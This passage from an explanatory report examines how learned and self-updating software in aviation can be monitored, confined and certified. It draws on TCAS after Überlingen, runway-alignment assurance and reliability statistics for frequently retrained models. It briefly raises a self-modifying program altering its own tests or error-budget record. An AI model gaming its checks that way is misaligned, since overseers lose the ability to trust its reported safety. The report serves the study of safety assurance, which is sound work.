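| With the filter and a penalty for crowding | 0.021% | 451 s | 0.056% | 661 s |

Training with both the filter and the penalty gave the shortest trips and the fewest violations, although the safety advantage was tiny in the crossing scenario. Training with the filter alone more than doubled the violations in that scenario. A program that learns with a filter may rely on it and fly into positions where the filter cannot help.

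Choi and colleagues state that their guarantee covers only pairs. They describe the scenarios as emergencies in which central traffic control has failed during congestion. Working central control would presumably do better, but a fallback matters most in emergencies. *Separation Assurance between Heterogeneous Fleets of Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2026) suggests that the rare collisions between its simulated drones have a similar cause. In dense traffic, one aircraft's manoeuvre may confuse others or delay their reactions.

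ACAS X simplifies coordination between two equipped aircraft by making one of them the leader. The leader chooses its maneuver first and sends the other a message such as "do not climb". This works because collisions usually involve only two aircraft and the equipment follows a common standard. Competing drone companies with different learned programs would have to agree on a similar rule, or one company's fallback could disrupt another's.

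### Arguing that the rest of the network is harmless

Even with a good monitor, a developer has to convince a regulator that the combined system is safe. Under the Overarching Properties, a framework that the FAA and NASA are exploring, the developer could do so by arguing that the system has three properties: intent (its description is correct and complete), correctness (it does what the description says in foreseeable conditions) and innocuity (nothing else in it causes unacceptable harm).

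*Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026), a report GE wrote for the FAA, applies the framework to a hypothetical system at level A, the strictest assurance grade. The system keeps an aircraft on the runway's centre line after touchdown. Cameras on the nose and both wings each feed a separate neural network, which estimates the aircraft's distance from the line and its angle to it. A flight management computer combines the estimates and steers through the autopilot.

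The GE team assessed innocuity, the hardest of the three properties to show for a neural network, by looking at the network's outputs. It counted any output that could contribute to an accident as a failure, including an error on an image unlike those in training, and required the developer to find and deal with each type of failure. If the network could not detect its own error, another component had to. In the example, the flight management computer must announce a failure if all three estimates disagree for ten cycles in a row.

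That rule would catch one kind of error but miss a more worrying kind, in which the three networks agree on a wrong answer. If they all learned from the same images, the same glare or worn paint could mislead them in the same way. The average squared error of the network in the study was four to six times as large at night as in other conditions, so its typical error was a little over twice as large, and three copies of it would share that weakness. The rule also delays the announcement. If a cycle lasted a tenth of a second, an airliner rolling at 60 metres a second would travel 60 metres before the announcement.

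The GE team considered a version with no human present. Because an announcement protects people only if a person or another system can respond to it, that version would need a fallback that stops the aircraft on the runway without using the cameras.

Paul and colleagues admit that it is hard to prove a developer has identified every failure, and that nobody yet knows how to state a network's probability of failure as engineers do for a sensor. Their network is also very simple. It receives images shrunk to 8 by 16 pixels so that its creators could examine it with a verification program. A commercial system would probably need much more detailed images, which would make its network harder to verify. The report is research, not FAA policy. It is valuable because it makes a developer list what could go wrong and name the component that would deal with it, which also gives investigators someone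 to ask if that component fails.

### A whole network has no single safe fallback

Confinement works best when a simple manoeuvre makes the situation safer, such as levelling the wings or turning away. A routing tool like SMART plans traffic for an entire country, and no comparable manoeuvre exists for a national plan. Stopping all departures, as the FAA did on 13 November, keeps more aircraft from joining the traffic, but those already in the air still have to land before their fuel runs low. Sending them back to their original routes could put them into the storm the tool was steering around. Holding them near their destinations fills the airspace there.

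Engineers could still confine such a tool one limit at a time. A simple program could reject any plan that gives a sector more flights than its controllers can handle, leaves an aircraft short of fuel or sends one through closed airspace. These checks would work even if nobody could explain why the tool chose the routes, and there is usually enough time during planning for the tool to produce another plan.

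These checks are less independent than they look. The number of flights a sector can handle depends on where the storms will be, so a monitor that uses the tool's weather forecast will repeat that forecast's errors. A monitor with its own forecast and its own model of national traffic would be about as complicated as the tool, and someone would have to assure it too.

Handing the job back to people also has a limit. Suppose SMART became so good at fitting flights together that it routinely scheduled more traffic than human traffic managers could handle. If it then failed on a busy afternoon, they would inherit a plan they could not run. As with the two airliners, the switch would have to come while the fallback could still work, so the schedule would always need spare capacity. Keeping that capacity would sacrifice some of the efficiency the FAA bought the tool to provide.

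## The case for letting the machine decide where it performs better

Handing a job back to people protects passengers only if people do it well. Where software does it better, giving a person the final say may make flying more dangerous. Supporters of letting the machine decide argue that if a system prevents more deaths than the person it replaces, keeping that person in charge leads to avoidable deaths, whether or not anyone can explain the system.

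### When a veto makes things worse

Suppose aircraft get into 10,000 dangerous encounters, of which software would mishandle 10 and controllers would mishandle 50. Leaving the decisions to controllers then means 40 more failures. Giving controllers the software's advice and a veto does not necessarily help, because a controller who overrules the software at every disagreement gets the same results as one without it.

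A veto improves on the software only if the person is right more often than the software in the cases where the person uses it. A controller who performs worse on average should therefore keep the veto if they reliably recognise the software's mistakes. The case for letting the machine decide depends on showing that people cannot tell its mistakes from its successes in the time they have. Investigators reached roughly that conclusion about pilots and TCAS, the onboard collision-avoidance system, after a collision over southern Germany.

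### Two instructions over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev 154 was flying from Moscow to Barcelona at 36,000 feet with 60 passengers and nine crew. A Boeing 757 freighter with two pilots was crossing its path at right angles at the same altitude. A control centre in Zurich was responsible for the airspace. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the official account by Germany's air accident investigator, the BFU, describes a single controller working at two screens while a colleague rested, a practice that managers had tolerated for years. Maintenance work had disabled the visual conflict warning and the main telephone lines. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger and tried 11 times to phone Zurich.

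TCAS gives two kinds of alert. A traffic advisory points out another aircraft, and a resolution advisory tells the crew to climb or descend. When both aircraft have the equipment, the two units coordinate so that one crew climbs and the other descends.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | Both crews receive a traffic advisory |
| 21:34:49 | The controller starts telling the Tupolev to descend quickly |
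| 21:34:56 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats the instruction to the Tupolev |
| 21:35:10 | TCAS tells the Boeing to descend faster |
| 21:35:19 | The Boeing's crew reports a "TCAS descent", which the controller does not hear |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

A co-pilot with no assigned duties on the Tupolev pointed out the TCAS instruction to climb. The instructor in command replied that the controller was guiding them down. The Boeing's crew followed their own TCAS instruction to descend, so the two aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

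Simulations for the investigation showed that the aircraft would have passed safely if both crews had followed TCAS. The BFU also concluded that the controller's instruction, though late, would have prevented the collision if TCAS had not reacted. Because either source of instructions would have worked alone, the accident is weaker evidence that machines outperform controllers than people sometimes assume. It mainly shows that crews need to know in advance which instruction takes priority.

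There were good reasons to choose TCAS. It recalculated the time to the closest approach every second, while the controller's radar picture refreshed every 12 seconds. The controller also told the Tupolev's crew that the other aircraft was ahead to their right when it was ahead to their left. He could not see that TCAS had issued instructions because the equipment did not send them to the ground. FlightGlobal reports that pilots are similarly advised to trust the onboard system first because it has faster and more accurate data than the controller.

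### How the alert came to outrank the controller

The rules in 2002 were contradictory. ICAO training guidance from 1997 told pilots to follow the alert if it conflicted with a controller's instruction, but ICAO's operating procedures left pilots free to use their "best judgement and full authority" in resolving a conflict. The Tupolev's manual called air traffic control the most important protection against collisions, yet also prohibited manoeuvres against a TCAS advisory.

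The BFU thought this freedom was incompatible with the way TCAS works. It accepted in principle that pilots should have the final decision, but found that they had no better basis for that decision than TCAS could give them. In October 2002 it recommended that ICAO require pilots to obey the alerts whatever a controller told them.

Under ICAO's revised procedure, pilots must respond to an alert immediately, follow it even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, and never manoeuvre in the opposite direction. ICAO's Council adopted a related amendment on 13 March 2003, applicable from 27 November (ICAO, 2003). It added instructions and training requirements for collision avoidance to the matters that airlines have to cover.

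This is aviation's clearest transfer of authority to a machine, but it is limited. Pilots still fly the manoeuvre, and they may disregard the alert if following it would endanger the aircraft. Warnings of a stall, wind shear or nearby ground take precedence over it. Under a European operating rule described in *ACAS Regulation and Procedures*, the alert overrides only the vertical part of a controller's instruction, and pilots must deviate from their clearance as little as possible and return to it promptly.

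EUROCONTROL (2007), the European air traffic organisation, describes a later conflict in which the rule worked. A controller told a Boeing 737 to climb immediately, while TCAS told the 737 to descend and an Airbus A320 to climb. Both crews followed TCAS, and the aircraft passed 1,080 feet apart vertically and 1.6 nautical miles apart horizontally.

### Systems that take the controls

TCAS leaves the flying to the pilot, but some fighter aircraft have a system that takes over. When the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) detects that an aircraft is about to hit the ground, it rolls the aircraft upright and pulls it up without any action from the pilot. There is an override, according to Defence Blog.

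The Air Force Research Laboratory's undated page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system (Auto GCAS) with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. The laboratory attributes 75 percent of F-16 deaths to flying a working aircraft into the ground and estimates that Auto GCAS can prevent 98 percent of those. If both figures are right, it could prevent nearly three-quarters of all F-16 deaths. In one rescue, on 5 May 2016, a pilot from an allied country had lost consciousness during a training manoeuvre, as Air & Space Forces Magazine reports, so a veto could not have helped.

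False activations also matter, because an unnecessary pull-up could ruin a mission or endanger other aircraft. According to Air Combat Command, the laboratory's tests included 103 flights and 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure. That is good evidence that the recovery works once triggered, but weaker evidence of how often the system intervenes unnecessarily in ordinary service. The Air Force does not appear to have published a count of unnecessary interventions.

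Civil aviation has a similar system for landing. In an emergency, Garmin's Autoland can activate itself, fly a small aircraft to an airport and land it. AvBrief's *Autoland Saves King Air, Everyone Safe, FAA, NTSB Launch Probes* reports that Garmin confirmed Autoland was first used outside tests and demonstrations on 20 December 2025. A Beechcraft King Air with two pilots and no passengers had lost cabin pressure after leaving Aspen, Colorado. The pilots put on oxygen masks and decided to leave Autoland engaged, according to heise online's *Garmin Autoland lands King Air autonomously in emergency for the first time*, and it landed the aircraft near Denver.

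Early reports suggested that the pilots had been incapacitated, but the operator has since said that they were conscious and capable throughout, according to Aviation A2Z's *Garmin Autoland Lands Plane But Pilots Were Not Incapacitated* (2025). The flight therefore shows that Autoland can work in a real emergency, but not that it did better than the pilots would have. The case for Autoland is much stronger when the only pilot has collapsed and the passengers cannot fly.

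### London's argument from medicine

Engineers can explain how TCAS and the others are meant to work, so these examples do not establish that an opaque system deserves the same authority. The philosopher Alex John London has made that case for opaque systems in medicine. Doctors used aspirin against pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they still aren't sure how lithium stabilises mood. They could rely on both drugs because experience and testing had shown the benefits.

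Treatments based on plausible explanations have also harmed patients. Surgeons long removed as much breast tissue as they could, on the theory that this would stop cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed that the theory was wrong. London adds that a doctor's own judgement about an unusual patient may be as hard for others to inspect as a neural network. If an opaque system detects disease more accurately than the alternatives, choosing a less accurate one because people can follow it may lead to more deaths. Experts may also be poor judges of when to overrule such a system. In *Groundhog Day for Medical Artificial Intelligence*, London observes that professionals routinely overestimate their own performance and underestimate statistical methods.

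London attaches strict conditions to this argument. Regulators should allow a system to do only the tasks on which tests have established its accuracy. Developers should test it in varied settings, find where it stops being reliable and compare it with people who do the same task, and someone should keep checking it after it enters use. Other writers on medicine are more cautious about letting such systems act alone. Blackman, reviewing the debate in 2025, found a compelling case against autonomous black boxes but not against every medical tool that lacks an explanation.

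### Is aviation like medicine?

London contrasts medicine with structural engineering, where experts know enough about causes to explain why a bridge will stand. Aviation resembles both. Engineers understand how an aircraft climbs and turns, so by using an opaque collision-avoidance program they may give up an explanation they could have had. They know less about how a storm will develop or how delays will spread across a country. London's argument therefore seems to support opaque congestion forecasts better than opaque collision warnings, even though the most persuasive examples of machine authority come from collision avoidance.

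Forecasting congestion is also different from choosing a route. In a medical example that London discusses, a neural network predicted that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than those without it. The prediction matched real outcomes because hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care. A hospital that gave them less care because of that prediction would have put them in danger.

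A routing tool could make the same mistake. Its training data might show few injuries on routes close to storms because crews there had slowed down, strapped passengers in or flown around the worst weather. The tool might then send more flights that way, including some whose crews had no room to deviate. Testing its predictions against past flights would not reveal the problem, so someone would have to try its recommendations and measure the results.

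Doctors can often show that one treatment is better than another with a randomised trial, because enough patients recover or die for a difference to appear. Fatal airline accidents are too rare for such a trial. To be 95 percent confident that a system causes fewer than one fatal accident in 10 million flight hours, researchers would need about 30 million hours without a fatal accident. The Air Force can assess Auto GCAS more easily by examining each recovery and judging whether the aircraft would otherwise have crashed. Nobody can identify a comparable moment when a tool that plans routes hours ahead saved a life.

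"Better" is also harder to define for routes. Everyone agrees that two aircraft should not collide, but a routing tool has to weigh delay against fuel, turbulence and the interests of competing airlines. People must decide how much each matters before anyone can say the tool outperforms a planner.

### What a self-improving routing tool would share

The collision-avoidance logic in both aircraft at Überlingen was fixed rather than self-improving, and its designers could state the conditions for every alert. The accident still provides an argument for changing such logic faster. TCAS could reverse its instructions if a crew flew the wrong way, but only once the aircraft were more than 100 feet apart vertically in the new direction. The Tupolev and the Boeing stayed within 100 feet of each other vertically as they descended, so TCAS did not reverse its instructions.

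Engineers had developed a correction before the accident. Simulations showed that the corrected logic would have reversed the instructions and kept the aircraft apart, provided the Boeing's crew followed their new instruction. A quicker update might have saved 71 people. But the correction changed a rule that engineers could read, and they could replay the collision to see its effect. The developers of an opaque tool could also replay an incident on a retrained version, but they would find it harder to know what else the retraining had changed.

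TCAS also has a very narrow task. It tells crews how to move vertically for a short time, and it stops doing so near the ground. The Tupolev's manual gives the lower limit as 900 feet in a descent. In the January 2025 collision near Washington, the airliner was too low for such an instruction. Scientific American's *Can AI Replace Air Traffic Controllers?* reports that tower controllers saw warnings at least 20 seconds beforehand and tried to alert both aircraft, but could not prevent the accident. This gap is a reason to develop a system that can act near the ground, but it does not show that existing software would be safe with wider powers, and a national routing tool would need far wider powers than TCAS has.

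Airlines must also train crews to follow the machine's instructions. The Tupolev's pilots had taken a TCAS course but had never practised with it in a simulator, which the BFU considered a disadvantage. Airlines can teach a fixed response to a fixed alert, but training crews to use a routing tool that changed every month would be harder.

Emergency systems and routing tools differ most in how much time people have to respond. A pilot has about five seconds to begin responding to a TCAS alert, and an unconscious fighter pilot cannot respond at all. Dispatchers and traffic managers have much longer, so urgency is a weak reason to let a routing tool make the final decision.

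The BFU noted that TCAS makes sense only if crews everywhere comply with it. A national traffic plan produced by a routing tool may also fail if only half the airlines follow it, because the others may fill the airspace that the plan had left free. This justifies making the plan binding once somebody has chosen it, but not leaving the choice to software, because a human traffic manager could issue a binding plan too.

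Giving a machine authority is also less risky when nobody depends on it for ordinary work. At the time of the collision, rules allowed an aircraft to fly for up to ten days with TCAS out of order. ICAO also said that such equipment should not affect whether an area needs air traffic services. TCAS could therefore override a controller in an emergency without replacing one. An airline or the FAA would lose that protection if it cut its planning staff because a routing tool performed well.

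### Ceding the action without ceding answerability

People may still have to account for the result when a machine decides what to do. ICAO's rules in 2002 and FAA guidance from 2001 both addressed responsibility after a TCAS alert, and neither made TCAS itself responsible. Under the ICAO rules, when a crew left its clearance to follow an alert, the controller stopped being responsible for keeping that aircraft apart from others affected by the manoeuvre. The responsibility returned when the controller acknowledged the crew's report that the aircraft was back on its clearance or returning to it with new instructions. The FAA guidance stated that a crew that did not respond to an alert effectively took responsibility for the safety of the flight.

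People could also explain what TCAS had done. The manufacturer helped investigators recover data from the Tupolev's damaged memory chip, and specialists replayed the encounter to check that the alerts followed the design. The BFU did not assign blame, but it addressed its recommendations to ICAO and the Swiss, Russian and American aviation authorities, which could change the rules, staffing, training and manuals.

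An opaque routing tool would make that kind of explanation harder, but a person could still give a useful answer. A doctor can justify prescribing lithium with evidence that it helps similar patients, without knowing how it works. A traffic manager could likewise show that a tool had outperformed planners in similar weather and that the flight was within the tool's tested limits. That would explain why the manager relied on the tool, though not why it chose a particular route. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even approximate explanations can help clinicians justify their decisions. They might also help traffic managers, although Rudin warns that an approximation is sometimes wrong.

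The FAA has not yet published enough evidence for a manager to defend SMART in this way. A system at EASA's Level 3B acts with no person involved, so the organisation that put it into service would have to provide the justification. The argument from performance does not require that nobody be responsible, though some philosophers would welcome such cases. Evidence that software saves lives is a reason to let it act, provided the evidence describes the version in use, and the people who rely on that evidence can still be required to produce it.

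## Can safety evidence keep up with a system that keeps changing?

A safety record describes the software that was in use at the time. When the maker releases a retrained version, somebody has to decide how much of the old record still applies. This may not matter much for minor failures, because a few weeks of use will produce a new record. But airlines don't fly enough to prove from experience alone that even unchanging software is safe from failures that could destroy an aircraft.

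### How much failure-free flying can prove

Suppose a system fails at a constant rate of *λ* per flight hour. The chance that it runs for *t* hours without failing is e^(−*λt*). A failure-free run can't show that *λ* is zero, but it makes high values implausible. To state a limit with confidence *C*, engineers find the rate at which such a run would have had only a 1 − *C* chance of happening:

e^(−*λt*) = 1 − *C*, so *λ* = −ln(1 − *C*) / *t*

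At 95 percent confidence, −ln(0.05) is about 3, so the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3 divided by the number of failure-free hours. Showing that a system fails less than once in a billion hours, aviation's limit for a catastrophic failure, therefore takes about 3 billion hours without a failure. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours. US airlines together flew an average of 17.6 million hours a year between 2010 and 2021, according to *The Adaptable and Resilient Safety System*, by Prinzel, Krois and colleagues. At that rate, they would need about 170 years to fly 3 billion hours.

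The formula follows from a model in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli. Flight software receives inputs many times a second and has a tiny chance of failing on each. Over a long period, those chances combine to give the exponential curve above. The paper considers a requirement ten times stricter, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. A single test unit that just met this requirement would run for an average of 1.1 million years before its first failure. With ten thousand units running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years.

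Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion with Bayesian statistics, in which an assessor starts with a degree of belief and updates it as evidence arrives. An assessor with no prior opinion who has watched a program run for 1,000 hours without failing should give even odds that it will run for another 1,000 without failing. Giving even odds on a billion hours would require watching it run for a billion hours without failing. An assessor who claims more after a shorter test needs another source for the extra confidence, such as the record of the design method, and has to justify it.

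Littlewood and Strigini thought that aviation's reliance on disciplined development left a gap, because following good practice does not show that a program is as reliable as required. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they looked back and found that their basic message still held. Faster computers could simulate far more operation, but the result depended on both the simulator and the program that judged its results being correct.

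Software that makes decisions less often can be tested in less time, provided each case can be tested quickly. If a system handles ten inputs a second, Butler and Finelli's stricter requirement takes 1.14 million years of testing. If it handles one an hour, and engineers can test each case in a tenth of a second, the time falls to 32 years. At one a day it falls to 16 months. Routing tools make far fewer decisions than a flight-control computer and could be tested on years of recorded traffic. But they may still take long to test, because systems that decide less often usually take longer to process each input, and somebody has to determine whether each answer was right. Judging the answer is hard for a national traffic plan, because nobody knows how the day would have gone if airlines had followed it.

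### A new version every week

Suppose a fleet flies 350,000 hours a week, slightly more than all US airlines together, and every aircraft receives a retrained version of a program each Monday. If a version has not failed by Sunday night, it has run for 350,000 flight hours, and we can be 95 percent confident that its failure rate is below 3 ÷ 350,000 per hour, or about 8.6 failures per million hours.

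| Failure-free experience with one version | Hours | Highest plausible failure rate per hour (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| One week on 1 percent of the fleet | 3,500 | 8.6 in 10,000 |
| One week on the whole fleet | 350,000 | 8.6 in a million |
| One year on the whole fleet | 18.2 million | 1.6 in 10 million |
| 165 years on the whole fleet | 3 billion | 1 in a billion |

The weekly figure is about 8,600 times the limit for a catastrophic failure. It falls just inside the limit of one in 100,000 hours that the FAA commonly uses for major failures, so a week of flying by a very large fleet could provide enough evidence for a function whose failure would be major. But the evidence arrives too late to be of much use, because the maker replaces the version it covers when the week ends.

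The same arithmetic limits how often a maker could release updates if the evidence for each version had to come from service. A version would have to stay in use for about nine weeks to support a claim of one failure in a million hours, and about 20 months to support a claim of one in 10 million. A smaller fleet would need proportionately longer, so an airline with a tenth of the flying hours would have to keep the same version for more than 16 years to support the one-in-10-million claim.

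These figures also assume that one week of flying resembles the next, but a version used only in June, for example, has not been tested in snow. Failures can be correlated too, because hundreds of flights may meet the same storm. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) finds that in such cases more failure-free testing can eventually reduce an assessor's confidence, unless the assessor was confident enough at the start. This is probably because a long run of successes may mean only that the tests were too similar.

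### What SMART's first 180 flights can show

We can apply the same rule to the 180 flights that SMART helped to reroute in its first 50 days. The published figures don't cover harm, but if none of the reroutes caused any, we could be 95 percent confident that fewer than about one in 60 such reroutes (3 ÷ 180, or 1.7 percent) would cause harm.

The real risk is presumably much lower, since controllers still keep the aircraft apart, but that judgement rests almost entirely on what people know about controllers, not on the 180 flights. Showing from experience that fewer than one reroute in a million causes harm would take about 3 million reroutes, or more than 2,000 years at the pace of the first 50 days. Wider use should produce reroutes faster, but if the company replaced the model along the way, the evidence for each version would come only from its own reroutes. If a new model had arrived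 after 90 of the 180 flights, the limit for each version would have been about 3.3 percent.

### Why the records of successive versions don't simply add up

Even if the versions are related closely enough for their hours to count together, a year of weekly versions on the large fleet would amount to 18.2 million hours. That would give a limit of 1.6 failures in 10 million hours, still about 165 times too high for a catastrophic failure. The limit would also apply only to the average of the 52 versions, so the version now in use could be far worse.

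Testing software and repairing the faults it reveals can take far too long to reach the reliability that a flight-control system needs. Decades ago, engineers hoped that software would improve steadily as each repair removed a fault, and that the trend would predict how reliable the latest version was. Butler and Finelli extended this trend using experimental data on a program whose chance of failing on an input had fallen from 98 percent to less than 0.1 percent as testers removed faults. They calculated that testers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the required reliability, and that finding the last one would take 340,000 years, because the faults that remain in a good program rarely cause failures.

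Repairs can also make things worse. Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no upper limit to the damage a bad repair can do, and that running the software for a long time afterwards seems to be the only sure way to gain confidence in a repair. They cite evidence that some large systems eventually reach a point where another fix is as likely to reduce reliability as to improve it. A series of small improvements can build trust only if each one stays in service long enough to produce a convincing record and engineers understand how the parts affect each other.

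Retraining a neural network meets neither condition well. When programmers change one part of a conventional program, they can often show that the other parts are untouched and that the change cannot affect them. Retraining may alter every weight slightly, leaving no clear boundary between changed and unchanged parts. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) concludes that developers probably can't use data from earlier versions of a machine-learning component to support a reliability claim, because nobody can explain the models well enough. If people don't know why the old version was safe, they will find it hard to argue that the new one is safe for the same reasons.

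### Arguing that the new version is no worse

Some statisticians think discarding all the old evidence is too strict. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) shows what an assessor can conclude from being fairly sure that a new system is no worse than the old one. The assessor states only a few beliefs that are easy to defend, and a method called conservative Bayesian inference calculates the most pessimistic conclusion consistent with them.

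In the simplest case, the assessor knows that the old system fails with probability *p* each time someone uses it, and has confidence *c* that the new one is no worse. Before any tests of the new system, its expected probability of failure could be as high as:

1 − *c*(1 − *p*)

If the old version fails once in a million uses and the assessor is 90 percent sure that the new one is no worse, the new version's worst-case probability of failure per use is about 10 percent, because the remaining 10 percent of doubt allows for a version that fails every time. Nobody would expect such a version, and a few tests would rule it out, but "probably no worse" tells the assessor little about how bad the new version could be if it is worse. To keep the worst case close to one in a million, the assessor would have to be about 99.9999 percent sure.

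Evidence gathered before a change can still replace some of the testing needed after it. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers a self-driving car that has completed a winter without failure and must now drive in summer. The assessor is 90 percent sure that summer is no more dangerous, and 80 percent sure that the car fails less than once in 10,000 traffic situations in either season. Under these assumptions, 1,000 failure-free winter situations provide as much evidence as about 120 failure-free summer ones. The benefit levels off as the winter record grows, because more winter driving can't remove the doubt about whether summer is more dangerous.

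That example keeps the car's software fixed and changes only the season. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software updates to future work. An assessor can use public records to compare the weather in two seasons but has no similar way to compare two opaque networks, so 90 percent confidence would be harder to justify after an update.

A maker can also limit harm while new evidence accumulates. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes "confidence bootstrapping", in which a developer releases a system in stages and expands its use as failure-free operation supports stronger predictions. For the weekly program, the maker might start with 1 percent of the fleet. This would expose fewer passengers to a bad version, but the first week would then support a limit no lower than 8.6 in 10,000 per hour. A careful staged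 release would take much longer than a week, so it would not fit the weekly schedule.

### Approving a plan for changes in advance

Medical regulators have gone further than aviation regulators in allowing software to change after approval. In 2019 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed that a company could describe the changes it expected to make to a medical device that uses machine learning, along with the procedure it would use to check them. Once the FDA had approved both, the company could release changes that followed the procedure without seeking approval again. Congress wrote such plans into law in December 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance for AI devices two years later. A plan must describe the intended changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and the benefits and risks of the changes.

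An aviation version might let the maker of a conflict-detection aid retrain it on new traffic every three months. The plan could specify the sectors and aircraft types it covers, the test encounters, the number of missed conflicts allowed and the conditions for going back to the old version. The regulator would assess the procedure once instead of every release. This would go further than the FAA's present scheme, though the roadmap calls for methods that are "sufficient and proportional" to the revision.

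The main statistical danger is a slow decline that nobody notices. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, call this "bio-creep", a term from drug testing. A regulator usually allows a new version to be slightly worse on one measure if it is better on another, because requiring improvement on every measure would block many useful changes. If each version is compared only with the one before it, these small losses can accumulate. For example, if each weekly version may miss 0.1 percentage points more conflicts than the last, the system could miss 5.2 points more after a year.

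Comparing every version with the first approved one prevents that drift, but it also allows a new version to lose improvements made since then. Repeated testing is also a problem under either rule. If each test has a 5 percent chance of passing a bad change, and a maker submits 52 bad changes in a year, there is a 93 percent chance that at least one will pass. In simulations by Feng and colleagues, bio-creep occurred regularly under simple approval rules. Rules that controlled errors across the whole series of tests limited it and still approved most useful changes.

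The method evaluates only performance, so it treats simple models and neural networks alike. That makes it attractive for opaque systems, but it assumes that the patients and the source of the data stay the same, and that later records show the right answer. In air traffic, the first assumption fails whenever airlines change their schedules. The second often fails too, because controllers prevent the conflicts that would have shown whether an alert was right.

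A change plan also controls ordinary accuracy much better than it controls the risk of rare disasters. A hospital can find out within months whether a new version detects fewer strokes, but a change that raised the risk of a midair collision from one in a billion hours to one in 10 million could pass every test in the plan. Approved plans therefore seem suitable for routing tools and advisory aids, where errors are common enough to count, but not as the only protection for collision avoidance.

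### One error budget for all the updates

*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) applies a stricter version of the same idea to programs that modify themselves. It builds on the Gödel machine, an older theoretical proposal for a program that changes its own code only after proving that the change is useful. Such proofs are rarely practical for learned software, so the paper replaces them with a statistical test and limits the total chance of error over the program's whole life.

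Suppose the maker will accept a 5 percent chance of ever adopting a change that brings no improvement. It can divide that 5 percent among its tests by giving the *k*th test an error allowance of 0.05 ÷ [*k*(*k* + 1)]. The first test gets 2.5 percent, the second 0.83 percent and the tenth 0.045 percent. The allowances never add up to more than 5 percent, however many tests follow. Failed attempts also use up their allowances, so the maker can't keep submitting the same poor change until it passes by luck.

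Later tests need more evidence because their allowances are smaller. By a formula from Wu and colleagues, about 240,000 paired comparisons would give the first update a 90 percent chance of showing a one-point gain in accuracy. The 52nd would need about 460,000 for the same chance. Nearly doubling the evidence over a year seems manageable in a simulator but not in flight tests.

In one experiment, they applied the method to a program that classifies photographs. The first proposed update raised its accuracy on images kept for a final check from 65 to 77 percent and passed the test. The second looked slightly better during development but failed the test because it showed no gain on new samples. In a separate numerical experiment, adopting changes after only a quick check led to at least one useless or harmful change in 76.5 percent of 2,000 runs. With the error budget, no run adopted such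 a change, but the method needed about nine times as many evaluations. Testing each change separately also produced no errors in that experiment and needed slightly fewer evaluations, so the main advantage of a shared budget is its guarantee over a long series of changes.

The guarantee holds only if the measure of success and the conditions of use stay the same, each test uses valid evidence, and the program cannot alter the tests or the record of the budget. A routing tool could change its own conditions of use by doing its job, because each new version sends flights along different routes and so changes the traffic that the next version meets. Wu and colleagues describe a later framework, SEA, that combines similar tests with a broader software agent, but they do not prove that the whole system stays safe when the agent's own changes alter the conditions of use.

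Wu and colleagues also state that their guarantee does not limit catastrophic losses. A new version could improve on average and still contain a rare, fatal error. An error budget would help a regulator prevent a gradual decline, but it would not provide the 3 billion hours.

The FAA has also suggested recurrent certification for systems that learn in use. The regulator would re-examine the system at intervals, much as airlines regularly test their pilots. This assumes that the system stays acceptable between examinations. The assumption may be reasonable if the system changes slowly or within narrow limits, but an annual examination of a system that changed every week would leave 51 versions unexamined. Active monitoring could detect problems between examinations, but only those that leave some sign.

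### What happened when aircraft controllers adapted in flight

Aviation has tried learning in use before, with controllers that adjusted themselves during flight. The X-15, an American rocket plane, flew to the edge of space in the 1960s. Its control surfaces had little effect in very thin air and much more effect lower down, so no single control setting suited a whole flight. Honeywell's MH-96 controller, fitted to the third X-15, adjusted its own gain, or how strongly it responded to a given error. It raised the gain until the control surfaces began to oscillate slightly, then reduced it.

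The MH-96 worked on dozens of flights. On 15 November 1967, an electrical disturbance degraded the aircraft's controls during the climb. The pilot, Michael Adams, drifted off heading, and the aircraft entered a spin at about five times the speed of sound. It recovered from the spin but then began to pitch violently. The MH-96 kept its gain high when a lower gain might have let the oscillation die away, and the aircraft broke up, killing Adams. By the rule above, even 60 safe flights would have supported an upper limit of only about 5 percent on the risk of an accident per flight.

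*Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, 2010) re-examined the accident. Engineers in the 1960s had no general proof that an adaptive controller would remain stable as it adapted, and control theorists developed such proofs only later. In simulations of a severe control failure, a newer adaptive controller designed from such a proof kept the X-15 under control, while a model of the MH-96 did not.

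In the 2000s, NASA tested a neural network on a modified F-15 fighter. The network adjusted the control commands in flight when the aircraft did not respond as expected, which might help a pilot land after damage. In one set of tests, engineers imitated a failure by holding one of the tail's movable surfaces still. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes (2007) found that adaptation generally improved the aircraft's pitch response. But with both the software and the pilot adapting, there was also a tendency towards pilot-induced oscillation in roll, in which the pilot's corrections keep making the motion worse.

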